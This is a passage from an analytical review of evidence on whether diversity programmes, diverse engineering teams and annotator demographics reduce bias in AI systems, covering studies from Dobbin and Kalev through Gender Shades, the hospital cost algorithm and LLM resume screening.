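Diversity programmes include more than statements, and the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev have spent two decades studying, with various colleagues, which of the other parts work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) covers 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It draws on the staff counts that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on discrimination at work, and on a survey asking when each workplace had adopted each of seven programmes. It compares the managers at each workplace when it had a programme with those when it did not, allowing for changes in the local labour force and for trends that affected every workplace.

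The table gives the percentage change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the study found no statistically significant change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19 | +27 | +12 |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11 | +13 | +14 |
| Affirmative action plan | +9 | – | +4 |
| Mentoring | – | +24 | – |
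| Networking groups | +8 | – | −9 |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6 | – | −8 |
| Diversity training | – | −7 | – |

The programmes at the top of the table make particular people responsible for progress. A committee with members from several departments can look at the figures, ask why a department never promotes Black women and ask again the next year. Training is meant to improve every manager's behaviour, but it makes nobody responsible for the result. Training worked better for white women where the company also had a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan.

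Even the largest gains were small in absolute terms because the starting numbers were low. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the share of managers who were Black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

In the same analysis, a union contract had no clear effect on the odds for Black women or Black men in management, and the odds for white women were about 7 per cent lower with one. These data don't support the expectation that unions diversify management, but Kalev and colleagues included unions only as a background factor, and contracts from 1971 to 2002 are weak evidence about a petition by AI engineers. After a discrimination suit under the Civil Rights Act, however, the odds for white women rose by about 15 per cent, and those for Black women and Black men rose by smaller amounts.

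In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) extended the work to 816 workplaces and to Hispanic and Asian managers to find out why some reforms backfire. They theorise that managers support changes they help to carry out and resist rules that limit their freedom to choose. Sending managers to recruit at colleges should therefore help, while compulsory job tests and grievance procedures should do harm.

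Special college recruitment of women raised the odds of being a manager by about 14 per cent for white women and 9 per cent for Black women. Job tests, which employers had adopted partly to stop favouritism by managers, were associated with a fall of 10 per cent in white women's share of management jobs and 14 per cent in Black women's. As an example of how this can happen, the researchers cite the Swift meatpacking company in the 1950s, where white managers told Black workers that they had failed a test nobody had scored, then promoted white workers without testing them.

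The harm from job tests disappeared where the employer had a federal contract and so might have to justify its decisions to regulators. Having a diversity manager on staff removed the harm for every group except Black men and Black women. Whether a test did harm therefore depended on whether anyone was likely to check how managers used it.

These studies provide much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies at a single moment, but they aren't experiments. A new chief executive might set up a diversity committee and promote more women in the same year, and researchers would then wrongly attribute the promotions to the committee. Dobbin and colleagues tested for this by looking for "effects" in the three years before each reform began, when there should have been none. They found a few, though not enough to change the overall pattern. They couldn't observe managers' motives, so the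 explanation about resistance is less certain than the numbers.

### Diversity training

Training was the most common response to discrimination long before there was good evidence that it worked. Dobbin and Kalev (2018) report in *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* that 65 per cent of large US firms offered it by 2005, and that two-thirds of human resources specialists said it had no positive effects.

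The trial results are mostly consistent with the specialists' views. In 2009 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Donald Green reviewed 985 studies of efforts to reduce prejudice in schools, companies and other organisations. Where researchers had tested training properly, it had little or no effect on prejudice, and any effect rarely lasted. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled 492 studies, with nearly 90,000 participants, that tried to change implicit bias, the automatic associations people make between groups and traits. Training could shift these associations slightly for a short time, but it didn't reduce discrimination. In a large field experiment by Edward Chang and colleagues, training likewise lowered some groups' scores on tests of bias but didn't necessarily change how people acted.

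Kalev and Dobbin, who summarise these trials, point out that psychologists designed most of the courses and ran them carefully. Ordinary company training is probably worse. They also note that it is hard to change people's behaviour through a course even when nobody objects to the aim. Of 80 safety training programmes in one survey, only 25 changed what workers did and only 17 reduced injuries.

The content of a course seems to matter, however. Kalev and Dobbin followed more than 800 firms up to 2015 and separated courses about avoiding lawsuits from courses about working well with different kinds of people. After companies introduced legal courses for managers, the share of managers who were Black women fell by 14 per cent and the share who were white women fell by 12 per cent. After companies introduced the other courses, the share who were Black men rose by 10 per cent and the share who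 were Hispanic men rose by 14 per cent. About three-quarters of companies that train managers use legal courses. Companies chose their own courses, so differences between the companies may explain part of the difference in results.

If a course designed to stop managers from discriminating rarely changes what managers do, there is little reason to expect it to reduce bias in AI by changing how engineers sample data. Most such courses don't mention data sampling.

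Kalev and Dobbin are more hopeful about arranging work so that people from different groups cooperate as equals. Their best example is from the Second World War, when the US Army ran short of combat troops in Europe and placed Black platoons in some previously all-white companies. When researchers asked white soldiers how they would feel about serving in such a company, 62 per cent of those who had never done so said they would dislike it very much, compared with 7 per cent of those already in one.

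### Sixty thousand practice interviews

A study of coding interviews suggests that contact doesn't always help, though. Technology companies usually ask applicants to solve a programming problem while an interviewer watches. For *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) obtained records of about 60,000 practice interviews from an online platform where job-seekers prepare for this. The platform pairs two users on a video call. Each solves a problem while the other watches, and afterwards they rate each other.

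Women's average ratings for code quality and problem solving were lower than men's by about 12 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. About half the gap remained after the researchers allowed for automated measures of how well the code worked. The gap is small for any one person but can matter when a company selects only the highest-rated people. If ratings follow a bell curve and the company sets a cutoff that 10 per cent of men reach, about 8 per cent of women will reach it.

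Two experiments tested possible explanations for the gap. In the first, the platform gradually introduced automatic tests that showed both users whether the code ran and gave correct answers. Pairs were given access to the tests at random. If interviewers had rated women lower because they wrongly assumed that women wrote worse code, the test results should have narrowed the gap. Ratings rose for everyone, but the gap stayed the same.

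In the second experiment, the researchers asked computer science students to rate code that users had written on the platform, without any video. Half the time the students saw the programmer's first name, and half the time only initials. There was no gender gap in the ratings in either case, although there had been one for the same code on the platform. So the women's code was no worse, and knowing that a woman had written it didn't lower the rating.

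The remaining possible cause is the conversation itself. On the platform, the gap grew by 4 per cent of a standard deviation for every extra 15 minutes the pair spent together. It was also twice as large among interviewers who had studied in areas where people more strongly associate science with men. Amer and colleagues conclude that implicit bias comes into play when people meet face to face. This is plausible but not certain, because the students who re-rated the code were not the interviewers, although the researchers matched the two groups closely. Longer contact may have helped the soldiers in Europe but not the interview pairs because the soldiers had a common enemy and a shared task, whereas an interviewer's task is to judge the other person.

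The gap was about the same whether the interviewer was a man or a woman, so adding more women to interview panels, a common diversity measure, would probably not close it. Having someone who has never met the candidate grade the code might close it, and would cost very little. But these were practice sessions with no job at stake, and nobody has shown that real interviewers at AI companies behave the same way.

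### Who builds AI

According to Contexts, Google's first workforce figures, published in 2014, showed that women held less than 17 per cent of its technical jobs and that 2 per cent of its workers were Black. Five years later, West and colleagues put the Black share of the workforce at 2.5 per cent at Google and 4 per cent at Microsoft. Women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, and 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences.

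More recent figures are higher, though they count different things. The EEOC's 2024 report on high-tech work found that women were about 23 per cent of US workers in high-tech occupations in 2022, compared with nearly half of all workers. Black workers held about 7 per cent of these jobs and about 12 per cent of jobs overall. For AI in particular, the World Economic Forum estimated in 2023, from LinkedIn profiles, that women were about 30 per cent of the workforce worldwide, roughly four percentage points more than in 2016. The LinkedIn figure doesn't show an improvement on Google's 10 per cent, because it covers a much wider range of jobs than research posts at one company.

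Employment records contain no measure of algorithmic bias, so a company's workforce figures would look the same whatever its systems did.

The records are also not very good at showing who has authority. The federal forms that Kalev and colleagues used sort staff into nine broad job categories and put everyone above first-line supervisor under "management", so a manager who decides what a model should predict may be counted with one who runs the company canteen. Kalev and Dobbin add that many US companies look integrated overall but not when examined by job, because white and Asian men hold most of the technical jobs while women of colour are concentrated in customer service and in DEI departments themselves. A company can therefore improve its overall figures a lot by hiring into those departments, without changing who builds its models.

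### The retreat from diversity programmes

Large technology companies began to cut their programmes shortly before the federal government ordered any such cuts. In 2023 the US Supreme Court had ruled against considering race in university admissions. The ruling didn't cover employers, but it encouraged people to challenge company programmes. In December 2024 Amazon told staff that it was winding down some of its diversity programmes. In January 2025 Meta closed its DEI team, dropped its representation goals and stopped requiring managers to consider a diverse set of candidates for each opening. It cited a changing legal and political climate.

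Later that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which requires companies with federal contracts to certify that they run no DEI programmes that break anti-discrimination law. A false certification can expose a company to claims for three times the government's losses, a serious risk for a company that sells cloud computing to federal agencies. The order doesn't make all diversity programmes illegal, but companies have to guess which ones the government will object to. In February Google, a federal contractor, dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups. Apple kept its programmes, and its shareholders voted heavily against a proposal to end them.

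More pressure followed. In March 2025 the EEOC and the Justice Department warned that an employer may break the law by limiting an employee resource group to people of one race or sex. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that white, male or heterosexual employees who sue for discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. (A separate order in July, on ideological bias in AI models, concerns what the systems produce and not who works on them.)

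Executive Order 14173 also revoked a 1965 order that had made federal contractors take affirmative action and answer to regulators for it. This may matter more than the loss of targets or training. Dobbin and colleagues found that the harm from job tests disappeared among contractors exposed to this kind of oversight. If their explanation is right, some ordinary hiring procedures will now do more damage than before, including at companies that have kept their diversity staff. The certification rule may also push companies towards training that is mainly about legal risk, the kind Kalev and Dobbin found to backfire.

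No published study seems to have measured whether any of these cuts made a company's AI more or less biased. Such a study would be hard to do well because a researcher would need to run the same test on a company's systems before and after the cuts, and on those of a company that made none, while both kept replacing their models and training data for unrelated reasons. The cuts' effect on who works at these companies is also becoming harder to study. Google, Meta and Microsoft didn't publish their usual workforce diversity reports in 2025, and although large employers still have to send staff counts to the EEOC, the agency keeps individual companies' figures confidential.

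## Experiments on programmers and on the people who label data

To learn whether a different engineer would have built a less biased system, which employment records can't show, researchers have to give many engineers the same task and compare the results. Cowgill and colleagues did this in 2019 with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Other researchers have run experiments on pairs of programmers and on the people who label training data, whose opinions a model reproduces fairly directly.

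### Four hundred engineers and one maths test

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical facts that appear on a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills that included the test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a true score. The engineers trained their models on a sample from the survey, and then each predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, producing about 8.2 million predictions in all.

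The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups. The control group received biased training data, made up of people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at maths. Cowgill and colleagues call this a "dataset of convenience" in their registered plan for the experiment. It had the same kind of fault as the records of groups A and B in the worked example of sample selection. A second group received representative data. A third received the biased data and a plain reminder that it might be biased. The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection.

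The researchers scored every model on a representative population, whatever data the engineer had started with, so every engineer had a reason to correct the bias. For most of the engineers, the task was graded homework. The researchers randomly assigned each of these engineers one of two pass marks and one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

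The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with the true scores. They also gave the models pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender and checked whether the prediction changed. This second test would not be enough alone, because if men and women with the same background did score differently on average, an accurate model would also change its prediction.

### What made the models less biased

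Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers who had representative data built less biased models, and about a third of the benefit came from extra effort. They worked longer hours and responded more to the incentives. An extra hour of work improves a model more when the data are good, so they had more reason to work longer. A company that buys better data may also get better work from the engineers it already has.

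Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers. The gender comparison was in their registered plan. The result is stronger for gender than for race, because about 29 per cent of the engineers were women (roughly 115 people), while only about 5 per cent were Black or Latino (around 20 people, or five in each experimental group). Even a large difference could go unnoticed in a sample that small. The four-page summary of the experiment gives no effect sizes or margins of error for its main results, so readers can't tell how big a difference the study could have missed.

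The plain reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance (how widely they scattered) rather than their bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 60 and three engineers predict 50, 54 and 58. On average they are 6 points too low. If a reminder makes them more careful, they might predict 53, 54 and 55. The average squared error falls from 46.7 to 36.7, but they still underrate her by 6 points on average. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the reminder had made its system fairer.

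Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice, and as a group they built worse models than the engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers had partly expected this, and warned in their plan that programmers might fail to understand the techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly. Understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so those who understood the paper may simply have been better engineers who would have done well without it. Still, the result suggests that a company is unlikely to fix its models by circulating guidance without checking whether anyone uses it.

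### Why a mixed pair can beat two similar engineers

Women's models were no less biased than men's, but averaging predictions from a man and a woman cancelled out errors more often than averaging predictions from two men. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, meaning that their models tended to overrate and underrate the same people.

The size of this benefit follows from a short calculation. Suppose two engineers' errors each have variance s², and the correlation between them is r, where 1 means that the errors always move together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The sum of the two errors has variance s² + s² + 2rs². Taking the average halves the sum, which divides its variance by four:

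variance of the average = s²(1 + r)/2

If n engineers' errors each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the average of their errors has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/n). For two engineers, the variance is 0.9s² if r is 0.8 and 0.6s² if r is 0.2. Adding more engineers of the same kind doesn't help much. Ten engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 still have a variance of 0.82s², which is higher than the variance for two engineers with a correlation of 0.2. These correlations are illustrations, not results from the experiment.

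Averaging two engineers' predictions does not remove a bias they share. If each underrates women by 5 points, the average will also underrate them by 5 points. This is a serious limitation here, because most of the bias came from the data, and engineers who work from the same biased data will tend to share it. A mixed pair should therefore make a model more accurate, but may do little to close the gap between groups.

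The researchers also formed the pairs in this calculation by combining the predictions of people who had worked alone, whereas a real team usually writes one model together. To get this benefit, a company would have to ask its engineers to build separate models and then average them. It could probably get some of the same benefit by averaging models built with different methods, whoever wrote them.

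The correlation between two men's errors means that they are often wrong about the same people, not that either man is wrong more often than a woman. VentureBeat first covered the study under a headline that blamed white men, then corrected the headline and the text. The corrected article states that individually everyone was "more or less equally biased".

### Programmers who work together

About four-fifths of the engineers came from a university bootcamp. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, although 31 per cent had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The rest were freelancers, who averaged almost four years. More experienced engineers might have made better use of the technical paper, or noticed the fault in the data without it.

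The more important limit, which Fazelpour and De-Arteaga raise, is that the engineers worked alone on a task that others had already specified. An engineer might know that many women leave paid work for a few years to raise children and that a gap in employment is weak evidence of their ability in maths. She can't use that knowledge if the variable names are disguised and she can't tell which column records employment.

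A newer experiment covers the earlier stage, when a team decides what to build. For *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) put 54 software students into 27 random pairs and asked them to plan an AI system for assessing loan applications. Each pair discussed 24 possible features and rated them from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority). Eight features would make the system fairer, eight were neutral, and eight risked discrimination, for example by singling out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Afterwards the students privately reported their gender, race, sexual orientation and other traits.

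The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ+ member rejected an average of 5.23 of the eight risky features, compared with 4.29 for the 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual. But the pairs with an LGBTQ+ member gave top priority to fewer of the features that would make the system fairer, an average of 1.69 compared with 2.21. Across both counts, they averaged 6.92 good decisions out of 16, and the heterosexual pairs averaged 6.50.

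This is much weaker evidence than the title suggests. The researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was too small, and they decided after the sessions to group the pairs by sexual orientation, partly because that gave two sets of similar size. Judging by the averages, both sets gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 of the risky features. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs were firmer about rejecting bad ideas, but no less likely to approve them enthusiastically. Since nobody built the system, the experiment can't show whether any of this would have changed who got a loan.

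The students' explanations are more suggestive. Only the LGBTQ-diverse pairs explicitly gave inclusion as a reason for their choices. They also more often described reaching agreement through debate, while students in the other pairs tended to write that they had agreed smoothly. That fits the theory that people in mixed groups examine one another's views more carefully, although the students didn't know which pairs the researchers would later count as diverse, and may not have known each other's orientation. An LGBTQ+ student might also have made the same choices alone. An experiment would have to test the same people alone and in pairs to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the person.

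*The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) identifies six roles that diversity can play in a team, including helping it consider a system's wider social effects, but doesn't measure bias in a model. A much better test than any of these would be to have mixed and uniform teams choose the label, gather the data and build a working system, and then measure each system's bias.

### Whether annotators' identity changes their labels

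A hate-speech filter learns from posts that people, known as annotators, have marked as hateful or harmless, so their views can influence the filter. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did. A filter trained on the more conservative annotators' labels would tend to remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up insults aimed at them.

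Researchers disagree about how often identity matters in this way. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four collections of offensive or hateful posts, with more than 205,000 labels from over 8,000 annotators. They adjusted for some annotators being strict about everything. Without that step, 500 labels from one very strict woman would count as 500 separate pieces of evidence that women are strict.

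In two of the collections, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own, although an earlier analysis of one of them had found differences. Traits did matter in combination with one another or with particular words. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. In another collection, women seemed to give higher ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. Maurer and colleagues suggest asking many women from different backgrounds to label posts with slurs against women, since adding annotators to every post would waste money on posts that hardly anyone disagrees about.

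Fazelpour and De-Arteaga make a similar case for matching annotators to posts in their own dialect, and for relying more on people targeted by hate speech. They also warn that these annotators may suffer most from reading hate speech all day.

Two panels with the same demographics can disagree. Maurer and colleagues randomly split one set of annotators into halves with a similar mix of people and found that only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another collection, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they wanted it removed. These questions are very close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so the result is unsurprising and does little to help a company decide whom to recruit.

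Other recent studies also find that annotators' identity has a fairly small effect on their labels overall, with some exceptions. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in whether annotators called them sexist, and men and women labelled them similarly. But annotators from Africa had far lower odds of calling a tweet sexist than the comparison group. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators' political ideology had the strongest link with their labels, measuring 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether a post was speculation. Most links with education or place of residence were around 0.1.

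### Groups or individuals

If identity shapes labels, knowing an annotator's age, gender, race and education should help a model predict how that person will label a post. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 147,000 labels from 2,614 annotators for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. They trained a language model in four ways: on the text alone, with the annotator's four traits added, with an identification number for the annotator added, and with both added.

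When the model had already seen other labels by the same annotators, their demographic traits improved its predictions. Their identification numbers improved the predictions much more, and adding the traits to the numbers gave almost no further gain. When the model had seen no labels by the annotators, the traits gave practically no help. The traits helped most with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, and gave no consistent help with those who shared a common combination. The model was using the traits to identify individuals. If a panel has only one Hispanic woman of 42 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn how she labels without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

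Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They used more traits, including politics and sexuality, and a training method that moves the model's descriptions of two annotators closer together when the annotators agree and further apart when they disagree. On hate speech, their model scored 0.725 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.608 for a model that learned each annotator's habits separately, without any traits.

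Politics may well explain part of the difference, since it also had the strongest link with labels in the election study. But Zhang and Çöltekin tested their model on new posts, not on new annotators. Nearly all the annotators in their hate-speech test also appeared in the training data, and a longer list of traits makes it easier to identify individuals, so the same name-tag explanation could apply to their result. The test on new annotators is the relevant one for a company that wants to know whether recruiting more people from a group will capture that group's views, and Orlikowski and colleagues found almost no benefit in that test. They studied only annotators in the United States, so differences between countries could be larger.

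### Whether the labels change the model

Chatbots learn partly from people who rate their answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whose ratings a chatbot learns from. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

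The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, with the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. The researchers also varied several technical choices, and most of these had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

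| What the researchers varied | Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women's or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| How to handle disagreement | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method | Two common methods for learning from ratings | 0.139 |

Raters disagreed about most answers, and a majority vote discards the minority's view, so a company could recruit a varied panel and then lose most of the benefit by counting votes. Keeping every rating worked better than majority voting, which may be partly because it gives the model more examples to learn from. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well.

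These results need careful interpretation because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those white liberals would give. If so, models trained on white liberals' ratings would score higher whether or not Black or conservative users preferred their answers. The experiment shows that raters' identity can change a model's behaviour by a small amount, but it does not show that one group's ratings make a model less biased. Raters within each group also often disagreed about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

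Combining the judgements of different groups may work better than choosing one group. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), annotators judged whether a content filter should treat two sentences alike, and their answers varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test. Combining the models' predictions by vote improved accuracy for several demographic subgroups, much as averaging helped mixed pairs of engineers.

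If the pool of annotators doesn't match the population, a company can also correct for that afterwards. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes rebalancing the training data by repeating labels from under-represented annotators, like counting the under-sampled people twice in the worked example. This method can't supply the views of people who are missing altogether, and if only three annotators come from a group, repeating their labels also repeats whatever is peculiar to those three.

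Checks on finished models suggest that the problem is common. Many chatbots learn from a reward model, a program that scores possible answers in place of human raters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing the models to take a particular group's side didn't solve this. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found mismatches between language models' judgments and those of some demographic groups, across several models and tasks.

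A diversity programme for staff might not reach any of these raters. Ali and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, an online platform, and a company can do the same without hiring anyone. Whoever designs the training, rather than the raters, chooses the rating scale and decides what happens when raters disagree.

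## Deployed systems: who built them and what came before bias fell

To learn what leads a company to fix a system it already sells, researchers have to measure the system's bias before and after the company changes it, because they can't find this out by experiment. They have taken such measurements for very few products, and the best-documented case is commercial face-analysis software.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

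*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports a May 2017 test of three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, made the programs. Darker-skinned people were scarce in the standard test sets, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Of the people in it, 46.4 per cent had darker skin and 44.6 per cent were women. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and the least accurate misclassified about 35 per cent of them.

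The researchers sent the companies their results privately in December 2017 and named them in public the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii followed within about six months. In August 2018 Buolamwini and a colleague ran the test again, adding Amazon, which later halted sales of its face-recognition software to the police, and Kairos, a small specialist firm.

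For each program, the table shows the gap, in percentage points, between its highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates at every company, but their error rates at the three audited companies had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly. The companies' statements suggest that they mainly used more varied training data, though none published exactly what it had changed.

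The size of the remaining gap depended on the testing method. IBM reported that its new program misclassified 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, but the second audit put the figure at 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. Both audits also left out any face that a program failed to detect.

The audit is the most likely cause of these improvements. No law required them, and no known employee campaign had asked for them. Microsoft was the only company whose public response emphasised diversity in hiring, and it could hardly have changed its workforce much in six months. The founder of Kairos wrote that the issue mattered to him "as a minority founder", yet his company's program misread 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. The program may have been worse a year earlier, but having someone from an affected group in charge had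 not closed the gap.

Calling this an outside audit is slightly misleading. Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, but Gebru was at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the audited companies. Microsoft ended up with the smallest gap, though nobody has shown that this was connected to Gebru's position there.

The repairs also seem to have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later audit that used photographs of celebrities and covered several face-analysis tasks. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps in guessing sex, the task for which each had released an update after a public audit. Companies may therefore fix only the task that auditors publicise, and guessing someone's sex is arguably not the most important one. *Saving Face* cites transgender Uber drivers who couldn't start work because faulty face analysis had locked them out of their accounts.

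### The hospital algorithm

A US health-care algorithm used cost as a stand-in for illness, a flaw that more varied data would not have fixed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for a programme of extra care. Black patients at that cut-off had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

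The algorithm was biased because it predicted costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

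They also trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21 per cent when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The last label was less useful for anyone who mainly wanted to control spending, because the highest-risk patients it identified accounted for only 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent under the first.

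Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing this work. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a version with a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to put the change into the product but contains no measurements of bias in hospitals afterwards.

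Outside researchers with unusually good access to data found the fault and proposed the remedy. New York state regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company only after the paper appeared, too late to have caused the 84 per cent reduction. There is no sign that employees pressed for the change. The company may not have needed much pressure, because it could keep its data and methods and change only the label.

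Nobody has published the make-up of the team that built the algorithm, but its bias is unlikely to have come from one unusually uniform team. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used ones, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A more diverse team at this manufacturer would have had to question the industry-wide convention of predicting cost.

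### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

People inside Amazon found that its recruiting tool was biased against women. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh. From 2014 they built 500 models that looked for some 50,000 terms in job applicants' CVs. The team trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

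By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool did not treat men and women alike when it rated candidates for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. Amazon edited the models to ignore some of the terms, but this couldn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways.

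Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, and bias was only one of the reasons. According to Dastin's sources, the tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, and executives lost hope in it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

This case shows how a male workforce can produce biased training data, and people often cite it as proof that an industry dominated by men builds tools that favour men. A company that had employed more women for ten years would probably have had better records to train a model on, so hiring can affect a model, though slowly. But the report doesn't include who noticed the bias, whether the team had women on it or how large the gap was. Amazon stopped building the product instead of fixing it, and nobody measured a less biased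 version.

### Language models that screen candidates

Some employers now use general-purpose language models to read applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave such models CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or sex and compared how often each group got an interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed any gap. The instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

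Karvonen and Marks then altered how several models with public code and weights process text. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They worked out how those lists differed between, for example, male and female candidates, and removed that difference while the model read each CV. The gaps usually fell below 1 per cent and always stayed below 2.5 per cent.

The cause is clearer here than in the older cases because the researchers changed only one thing in the model. But they ran a simulation rather than studying a product that an employer was using. The direction of the bias also complicates the argument from lived experience. An engineer who had faced discrimination as a woman or a Black applicant might well have thought to test the model, but would probably have expected the opposite result, and the test still had to compare every group.

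Legal pressure on hiring software has so far produced few measurements of bias. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit of how the tools treat each race and sex. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a collective action proceed against Workday over a claim that its software screens out applicants over 40. Workday denies the claim. Such a case could force a company to disclose how its system treats different groups, but the ruling doesn't establish that the software is biased.

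### What before-and-after histories cannot establish

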